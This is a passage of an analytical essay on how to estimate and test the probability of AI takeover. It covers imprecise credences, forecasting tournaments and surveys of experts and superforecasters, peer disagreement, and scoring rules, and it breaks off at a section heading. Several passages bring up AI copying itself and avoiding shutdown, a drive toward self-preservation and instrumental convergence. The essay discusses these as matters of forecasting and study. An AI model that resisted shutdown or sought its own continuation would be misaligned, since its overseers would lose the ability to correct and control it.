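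Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong and that people whose credences are ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler finds that at least one version of the theory satisfies a slightly weaker form of Elga's principle. A 2026 effective altruism forum post that shares Elga's title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses his argument to dismiss the worry that impartial altruists have no reason to prefer any action to any other, since that worry depends on credences being ranges.

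Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't support uniqueness, because he says the evidence may permit several credences as long as each is exact. Ann's credence of 0.1% and Ben's of 20% could both meet his requirement.

Ranges have a different problem, which is that evidence may not narrow them. Someone who considers both Ann's and Ben's priors reasonable could start with a range from 0.1% to 20%. After the first piece of evidence, with its likelihood ratio of 10, the range would run from 1% to 71%. Someone who starts with the whole range from 0 to 1 will never narrow it this way, because for every credence in the range, some prior leads to it after updating. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses it as a general problem for ranges based on evidence. The obvious remedy is to leave out the most extreme priors, but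 then someone has to decide which ones are too extreme.

A defender of objectivity could say that the evidence also determines which range to use. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, combines ranges with uniqueness, so that the evidence supports exactly one range. Bradley argues that many ranges avoid belief inertia, and that ranges also solve the puzzle of the cube factory. Ranges might help with the cubes because a person no longer has to choose between the answers for length, area and volume, which are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. But giving equal probabilities to other powers of the length can produce any answer between 0 and 1. A range that included all these answers would bring back belief inertia, and including only some would require a reason to leave out the rest.

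A range from 1% to 30% for AI takeover still depends on judgement, because someone has to justify choosing it over a range from 0.1% to 50%. Leaving the edges vague makes them less arbitrary but harder to check. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a proof that no formula for grading ranges against outcomes can always encourage people to report their true range.

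A range can still be easier to defend than a point, because it claims less. People who would never agree on 10% might agree that 0.0001% and 99% are both unreasonable. Sometimes only one bound matters. Nanda's case for working on AI safety required a risk of at least 1%, and it would be just as strong whether the upper bound was 20% or 60%. But Kirsten questioned the lower bound that Nanda needed, asking why anyone should believe 1% over 0.001%.

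## What disagreement among informed people shows

In 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent four months debating existential risk. Superforecasters are people who have proved unusually accurate at short-range questions, such as who will win a foreign election. By the end, the median AI expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, on either side of Nanda's 1%. Seeing what happens when people share their evidence and arguments gives some idea of why they disagree.

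### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Its research director, Ezra Karger, describes the design in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts privately. Superforecasters then worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Next, the institute put them in mixed teams. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them, and they wrote more than five million words.

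The institute paid cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful. It couldn't reward anyone for being right about 2100, so for questions about the distant future it used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and they scored better the closer those predictions were to the actual forecasts.

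Hadshar gives median estimates of the risk from AI for two outcomes, extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) and catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dying within five years). The experts' median probability that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, and the superforecasters' was 2%.

The arguments changed few minds. At the start, the experts' median for extinction from AI was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger didn't put much weight on the change and thought news about AI safety during those months might explain some of it.

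The experts and superforecasters gave almost identical probabilities of extinction by 2100 from natural hazards such as asteroids, about 0.004%, so the experts did not simply give high numbers for every risk. The two groups disagreed about AI and nuclear war, which lack the long record that exists for natural hazards.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that the result would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and felt freer to do so when the answer would come too late to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not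 the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

The first of these findings can be explained without bias. As Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, a flat line and an exponential curve can be hard to tell apart near the beginning, so people with very different expectations for the century can sincerely make similar forecasts for the next few years. The overestimates are better evidence of bias, since participants had an incentive to predict one another accurately.

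Some of the problems were more mundane. Karger recalled exchanges in which an expert based a forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion, and neither made progress after that. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, remembered often waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the details by the time it came. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

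*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller and more intensive discussion that the institute held next. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics read, wrote and talked on video calls over eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

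The concerned group's median probability for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even the concerned group's small change had little to do with the sceptics. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

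Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Doubt about whether powerful AI is possible doesn't explain much of it either, because the sceptics gave a 90% probability, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers could change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold,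 from 0.1% to 1%.

Most of the disagreement therefore concerned what happens later. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from an assumption closer to Nanda's gorilla example, that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as it was for large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% probability, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI, which included large falls in population and in human well-being.

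People also fail to converge when they argue about subjects other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* collects the experiences of scholars who had worked on a joint project with people they disagreed with. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Estimates from 2026

Newer surveys also give very different figures, but much of the difference comes from what and whom they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the views of a regular expert panel in May and June 2026. The panel considered a future with slow AI progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and one with rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in existential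 risk and AI safety answered a broader question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

| Who answered | Outcome by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 0.38% |
| Concerned participants, 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 20% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 0.12% |
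| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 25% |
| Expert panel, June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people, if progress is slow | 2% |
| Expert panel, June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people, if progress is rapid | 10% |

One person could consistently give both the panel's 10% and the summit's 25%, because their questions covered different outcomes. A takeover that left everyone alive but powerless would count only under the summit's question, while a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity and left the survivors in charge would count only under the panel's. The summit's question also covered every cause, not only AI, and people read "disempowerment" in different ways.

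The estimates come from different groups of people as well as different questions. People who attend a summit on existential risk have usually already decided that the risk is serious. The two groups in the 2023 study were chosen because they disagreed, so the study can help explain disagreement but can't show how common each view is. The experts' 2022 estimate of a 12% chance of catastrophe and the panel's 2026 estimate of 10% concern roughly the same outcome. They don't show that experts have become less worried, because they come from different panels and the 10% assumes rapid progress.

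The word "catastrophe" can mislead too. The University of Queensland (2026) announced that experts in another study gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acted. But financial losses of more than $100 billion could count as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina caused losses on that scale in 2005.

Surveys that ask about reasons are more helpful. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people could always turn off a badly behaved system. The other saw future AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. About 63% of all respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard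 of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with ideas like this.

Some experts might worry more if they knew the arguments, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so their worry may come before their familiarity with the arguments. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came through a single fellowship. The 2023 study also counts against the view that unfamiliarity explains most of the disagreement, since its sceptics' estimates stayed near 0.1% after they learned the arguments.

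### Evidence about speed and evidence about takeover

Shared evidence may change people's views about how fast AI is advancing much more than their views about whether powerful AI would take over. If so, the rapid progress of 2026 could bring forecasts of AI's abilities closer together while estimates of the chance of takeover stay far apart.

The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, has revised its forecasts of the speed of AI progress several times. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a system that an AI company would rather keep than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slight changes in August. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's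 own contribution. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

That is one group of like-minded people, but a larger panel moved in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares how 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question in mid-2025 and spring 2026. The question was how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7 and the rise of humans scores 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap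 between them. The superforecasters' larger shift fits Todd's (2026) finding, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, that they had underestimated recent progress the most.

There is less evidence about takeover itself. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. So even if both groups had agreed that AGI would arrive by then, the experts' median would have been about six times the superforecasters'. The gap was wider between the 2023 groups. If a catastrophe from AI requires the powerful AI that both groups expected by 2100, dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by its estimate of powerful AI gives its implied probability of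 catastrophe given powerful AI, which is roughly 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics.

These figures show that people can agree about powerful AI and still disagree about takeover. They don't show that evidence fails to change beliefs about takeover, because none of these surveys asked the same people, before and after the advances of 2026, how likely takeover is given powerful AI. The expert panel gave its 2% and 10% in a single round of questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months, but someone can move the date earlier without thinking takeover any more likely once powerful AI exists.

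The hypothesis might also be true simply because everyone has seen much more new evidence about what AI can do than about whether anyone could keep control of systems far more capable than humans. The sceptics in 2023 said that a demonstration of AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown would raise their estimate tenfold, which suggests that they don't ignore evidence. They may have been waiting for a kind of evidence that theoretical arguments don't provide.

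### Different evidence, priors or biases

Informed people could keep disagreeing because they have different evidence, because they started with different priors, or because bias and selection have distorted the estimates. Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem makes it hard to explain lasting disagreement by different evidence alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that the theorem applies to rational Bayesians who have identical priors and common knowledge of each other's current credences and rationality. Common knowledge means that each person knows these things, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Under these conditions, their credences must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence.

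A small game shows how this can happen. Someone draws one of nine tickets, numbered 1 to 9, and numbers 3 and 4 win. Maria finds out whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Tom finds out whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or is 9. Both know how the other's groups are divided. The ticket is number 1, so Maria announces a 1/3 probability of winning and Tom announces 1/2. Maria then repeats 1/3. If her group had been 4–6, she would have learned from Tom's answer that the ticket was number 4 and announced a certain win. Tom can therefore rule out number 4, and he moves to 1/3 as well. They now agree, though neither has said which group they were told.

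The tournament's participants spent months exchanging reasons as well as numbers, yet the experts stayed at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%. This could not have happened if they had all shared a prior, reasoned perfectly and trusted each other to do the same. *The Unilateralist's Curse* singles out the assumption of identical priors as problematic, and also notes that it is hard to make everyone's honest estimates common knowledge.

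Different priors could explain much of what happened. The institute found that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered disease and nuclear war, as one would expect if they differed over how fragile the world is. The 2023 groups had a similar disagreement about how fast the world changes. The change in the gap between the groups is harder to explain this way. By Bayes' theorem, people who differ only in their priors should keep the same ratio between their odds however much evidence they share. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. These are medians of small groups, but some participants probably also disagreed about what the new evidence meant, as Ann and Ben did about deception.

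Bias and selection could have pushed the estimates either way. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%. Karger suspected that some of the most worried experts had been too busy working on the risks to take part, while three superforecasters told him they had declined because they didn't think the risks were real.

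The way people express small probabilities may matter even more. When the institute surveyed several hundred members of the public, their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. After the institute showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events, their median fell to 1 in 30 million. In a later test with different examples, several people chose the lowest probability on offer. When Karger described this in 2024, the institute had not yet tried it on experts or superforecasters, who are presumably more used to thinking about such numbers. Still, a 600,000-fold drop suggests that many people aren't reporting a settled credence when they give a percentage.

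Lasting disagreement can't prove permissivism, because a prior that the evidence permits looks the same from the outside as one produced by bias. My guess is that priors explain most of the gap in the 2023 study, where people understood each other's arguments, and that selection and bias matter more in the larger surveys.

### Disagreement as evidence

When people learn that equally capable people disagree with them, that is relevant to how confident they should be. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally well informed and equally good at judging a question. In David Christensen's example, two friends of equal ability work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Both should become less confident, since either could have made the mistake. Elga defends a general rule that people should give a peer's conclusion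 as much weight as their own. Kelly thinks the original evidence still counts, so a friend who added correctly has better reason to stand by their answer than one who didn't.

Identifying peers is harder in a dispute about AI takeover. Elga noticed that people who disagree about a subject such as abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so each has reasons to consider the other a poor judge of it. The concerned and sceptical participants could say the same about each other. Christensen would ask them for a reason to discount the other side that doesn't depend on the reasoning in dispute. Past accuracy would be one, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on short-range questions, so neither group can easily dismiss the other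 on those grounds.

People who do accept each other as peers still have to decide how to combine their estimates. The ordinary average of the 2023 groups' final figures, 0.12% and 20%, is about 10%. Taking the geometric mean of their odds gives about 1.7%. Both methods treat the two groups equally, so giving them equal weight doesn't determine which method to use.

Karger resisted the idea that the truth must lie somewhere between the experts and the superforecasters, and suggested checking whether a decision would change depending on which group was right. Sometimes the decision would be the same either way. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI, even though the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI was well below the 1% on which Nanda had based the case.

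## Whether such estimates can be tested

People can compare two weather forecasters by checking a few hundred of their forecasts against the weather. No one can do the same for existential risk, so experts and superforecasters have to settle their disagreement by argument rather than by track record.

### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days when they give a 70% chance of rain. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is well calibrated but can't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

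A scoring rule, which grades a stated probability once people know the outcome, also rewards the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. If p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the Brier score is:

(p − x)²

If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the logarithmic score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Log scores are never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. Lower Brier scores are better.

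Suppose a forecaster privately thinks there is a 70% chance of rain, but could announce a different figure.

| Announced chance of rain | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it's dry | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.76 |

Under both rules, the forecaster can expect the best score by announcing 70%. Statisticians call a rule proper if announcing the probability you believe always gives you the best expected score. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, prove that both rules are proper. They also show that a score designed for ranking earthquake forecasts, which treats the forecasters as gamblers, is generally not proper, so it can favour a wrong model over the true one on average.

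The two rules score small probabilities very differently. Serafini and colleagues consider an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, roughly what one model gave for a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the 2009 earthquake there. On average, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than any forecast above 2 in 1,000. Under the log score, a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty if the event happens.

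### What one outcome can show

A single outcome can refute a probability estimate only if the estimate is 0 or 1. Suppose one person gives AI takeover by 2100 a probability of 1% and another gives it 10%. If the century ends without a takeover, the first person will have given that outcome 99% and the second 90%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. An observer who started out equally confident in the two estimates would end up about 52% confident in the first. A takeover would be stronger evidence, with a ratio of 10 in favour of the second estimate, but it would not refute the first, because events with a probability of 1% do sometimes happen.

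People can only check forecasts of human extinction if humans survive, so the best score would always go to whoever gave the lowest probability, however large the risk had been. A takeover that left people alive, however, could in principle count against those who had thought it unlikely.

This also makes it hard to pay people for honest forecasts. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares the problem to that of a company that asks someone to estimate its risk of bankruptcy next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. The company can pay only if it survives, so the forecaster earns the most by estimating the risk at zero.

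### Trusting people with good records elsewhere

Nobody can build up a track record of forecasting extinction, so an obvious alternative is to trust people who have forecast other things well, such as superforecasters. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the superforecasting programme's average Brier scores, where lower is more accurate, were 25% to 70% lower than its competitors' on more than 400 questions over four years.

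But the organisers had deliberately picked questions about events that seemed between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefits of superforecasting methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They did not know how rare an event had to be before the methods stopped helping, because nobody had tested the methods on extreme risks.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. They would not become more worried about aliens, because skill at predicting elections has so little to do with alien landings. That is reasonable, but the example makes the indirect test look worse than it is, because making such a wild claim without evidence is itself a new reason to doubt the forecaster's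 judgement. There is no such reason to doubt someone with a good record who studies AI for months and arrives at 0.4%. Some habits that help with elections, such as noticing when an argument depends on one weak step, could also help with AI.

The 2022 tournament allowed a more direct check, because it included short-range questions as well as questions about 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk...*, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one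 predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

The two groups tied overall, but their accuracy differed by subject. Superforecasters were closer on green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, two climate technologies that both groups had expected to advance faster. Experts were closer on AI, though both groups underestimated its progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

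| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the ratios between the two columns makes these four results about 65 times as probable on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. That overstates the evidence, because all four results depended on the same rapid progress in AI, and a group that underestimated this progress on one question was likely to underestimate it on the other three. A fairer ratio is probably closer to those for single rows, which range from about 2 to 4.

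Participants who were more accurate on the 38 questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate participants had clustered around one estimate, that would have been some reason to prefer it. The absence of such a cluster doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to existential risk, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of skill, and many of them concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

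*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) preferred superforecasters' estimates of biological catastrophe to those of experts. One of its three reasons was that superforecasters had a better track record, though it called the evidence for this scant. The 2025 results weaken that reason further.

### Telling F from G

Even a very long forecasting record might not reveal whether someone exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event with a probability of one in a million.

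F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better log score. With the Brier score, each would have to make about a trillion. They conclude that a systematic tendency to overestimate extreme risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

The calculation compares F's average advantage with the amount of luck in the scores. Let ε be G's minimum of 0.01. F gains an advantage only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below ε, and the advantage there is small. Averaged over all forecasts, it comes to:

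log score: about ε²/4 = 0.000025

Brier score: ε³/3 ≈ 0.00000033

The number of forecasts needed for a 95% chance that F comes out ahead is then roughly:

n = 1.645² × V / (average advantage)²

V is the variance of the difference between F's score and G's on one forecast each. It measures how much luck affects the comparison. If they forecast different events, V is 0.5 for the log score and about 0.08 for the Brier score, and most of it comes from everyday events. F may lose simply because an event F called 60% likely didn't happen. Narayanan and Kapoor calculated only orders of magnitude, and including the constants makes the figures even larger.

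The result is very different if F and G forecast the same events, as people in a tournament usually do. They then get identical scores on every event with a true probability of at least 1%, so luck on those events does not affect the comparison.

| Forecasts needed from each person | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor's figures, different events | 100 million | 1 trillion |
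| With constants included, different events | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same events | 110,000 to 140,000 | 80,000 to 100,000 |

Of 100,000 shared events, only about 1,000 have a true probability below 1%, and about five of those will happen. The other 99,000 don't help distinguish F from G, so a tournament that asked only about events with a true probability below 1% would need about 1,000 questions.

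Larger exaggerations are even easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if the 1% estimates were accurate, there would be only about a 5% chance of that result. The same test for estimates of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 events.

Overestimating small risks is therefore detectable, but not from an ordinary forecasting record. Averaged over all kinds of events, G's log score would be about −0.500025, compared with −0.5 for F. To detect the overestimation, someone would have to collect hundreds or thousands of independent forecasts of rare events, and then argue that skill at forecasting those events carries over to AI. Earthquake researchers can meet the first requirement by dividing a region into small squares and forecasting each one, but researchers studying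 AI takeover can't do the same because there is only one Earth to forecast.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove a more general limit for forecasts that assign probabilities to a whole range of outcomes, such as how many people the next pandemic will kill. Someone can take a forecast in which enormous death tolls are almost impossible and mix in a tiny share of one in which they are much less rare. The expected score hardly changes, but the mixture gives far more probability to the very worst outcomes. Any proper scoring rule can fail to detect such differences, however large they are. The theorem doesn't support the claim about F and G, because they answer yes-or-no questions, and a large enough set of those would distinguish them.

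Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the log score encourages high estimates, since the penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite if the event happens. They think it is rational for an unsure forecaster to choose the higher end of their range. But a proper scoring rule like the log score rewards the ordinary average of the possibilities, as they acknowledge in a footnote. That average can be many times the lower end of the range without exaggerating the risk.

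### Rewarding agreement

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its distant questions. This method rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers, so they can be scored without waiting until 2100. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes having skilled forecasters in separate groups predict each other's median forecasts. If everyone expects the other groups to research the question carefully, their best guess about those groups' medians should also be their best guess about the truth.

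The incentive doesn't guarantee careful research. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Whichever number they settle on, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues suppose that Anna always works hard and that the others know at least one person does.

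They also assume that each person's research is unbiased, meaning that any errors are due to chance and don't lean in a shared direction. This is much harder to defend for AI takeover. Suppose an influential book contains a subtle mistake that leads nearly every careful reader to estimate the risk at 5%, when the evidence supports 1%. Those readers would predict one another's estimates perfectly, and someone who noticed the mistake would lose money by reporting 1% unless they expected the other group to notice it too. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams to spread information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is only 0.5%. But larger teams don't help if everyone misreads the same article in the same way.

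The method did well in an experiment with 1,284 people recruited online. They forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, including oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. Some earned rewards for accuracy, others for predicting what a panel of superforecasters would say, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the group predicting the panel was about as accurate as the group rewarded for accuracy, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the group predicting the panel did slightly worse.

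Lehmann points out that this experiment didn't quite test reciprocal scoring, because the participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters rather than those of a group like themselves. The researchers rewarded the superforecasters for being right about the actual outcomes, so the target was connected to the truth. A forecast of extinction by 2100 has no such connection, because nobody in either group will ever earn a reward for being right. Lehmann also cites a newer study by Atanasov and colleagues, in which a similar method improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did. That is encouraging for rare events in general, but the researchers could judge the method's success only because they could eventually compare the forecasts with something better.

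Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that reciprocal scoring has no objective truth to measure against, "only intersubjective truth". They call it a silver standard, to use alongside the gold standard of checking outcomes. It measures agreement, which is a good guide to the truth only if the forecasters have learned something about the question independently of one another. Repeating the 2022 tournament could make forecasts less independent. Narayanan and Kapoor note that its medians are now public, so future participants can score well by staying close to them.

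### Hickman's reply and earlier questions

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, defended forecasting against Narayanan and Kapoor by arguing that people make predictions whether or not they use numbers, and that it is harder to hold someone to a phrase such as "negligible risk" than to a percentage. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman told the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum that precise probabilities improved accuracy, especially for very rare events such as mass atrocities.

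Hickman's best example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. News coverage in the winter of 2021–22 was contradictory, and one headline two weeks before the invasion was "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. A single success can't show that 70% was right, but the forecast adds to a record that people can check. Forecasters had an answer within three months and could go on to dozens of other questions about the war.

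For AI, Hickman suggested tracking who gets shorter-range questions wrong. If the pace of progress keeps surprising someone, there is less reason to trust their claim that AI is all hype. This seems right for claims about how fast AI will advance, and the 2025 results already give some reason to discount superforecasters' views on that. Those results are a weaker reason to discount their views on takeover, since someone can expect powerful AI soon and still think people will control it.

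Hickman also illustrated how two people might use an early warning sign, in this case an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. One person puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, and the other at 10%. The sceptic gives the attack a 1% probability and would raise their risk estimate to 1 in 1,000 if it happened. The worried person gives the attack an 80% probability and would raise their estimate only to 10.2%. If the attack happened, it would clearly support the worried person's general picture of AI.

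Some errors in these estimates can be found before the outcome is known. Suppose a sceptic puts the total risk at 1 in a million, but also gives a 1% chance of an attack and a 1 in 1,000 risk after it. Those last two figures alone imply a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times the stated total, so either the total is too low or the sceptic's estimate should rise less after an attack. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, uses two other signs of inaccuracy. Rewording a question can change people's answers, and when their answers differ widely, only a few can be close to the truth. Failing such tests counts against estimates much more than passing counts in their favour, because people can be consistent and still be badly wrong.

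Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend groups of early questions that are each closely connected to the long-run outcome but not to one another. The answers would then provide separate pieces of evidence, unlike the four AI results in the 2025 follow-up. But researchers can't measure how closely an early event is connected to AI takeover, because they have no past takeovers to compare it with, so choosing the questions also takes judgement. The next questions from the 2022 tournament will be answered in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by a ratio of 9, and a no would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of less than 1.1. Either answer would be evidence mostly about the speed of AI progress.

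Such tests could cover some of the six steps in Carlsmith's argument, but not all. The first two steps are that people can build sufficiently advanced AI by 2070 and that they have strong incentives to use it. Observation may settle both, and forecasters can build up records on similar questions. If both are true, Carlsmith's 5% would rise to about 10%, the product of the other four steps. Researchers can also gather some evidence on whether safe systems are harder to build and whether systems cause serious damage in use. They can't observe humans permanently losing power in time to test a forecast of it, and this was the step on which the more expert people in Bates's survey differed most from the whole group. The closest events on which forecasts can be scored are losses of control from which people recovered. Researchers must again judge how much those reveal about a permanent loss.

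## Value judgements inside probability estimates

People can't score a forecast that humans will permanently lose power until they agree on what counts as losing it, and they disagree about that partly because they disagree about which futures are good. Value judgements could also affect an estimate when a forecaster decides whether the evidence is strong enough to announce a figure, or earlier, when a person forms a private credence.

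### Which futures count as catastrophes

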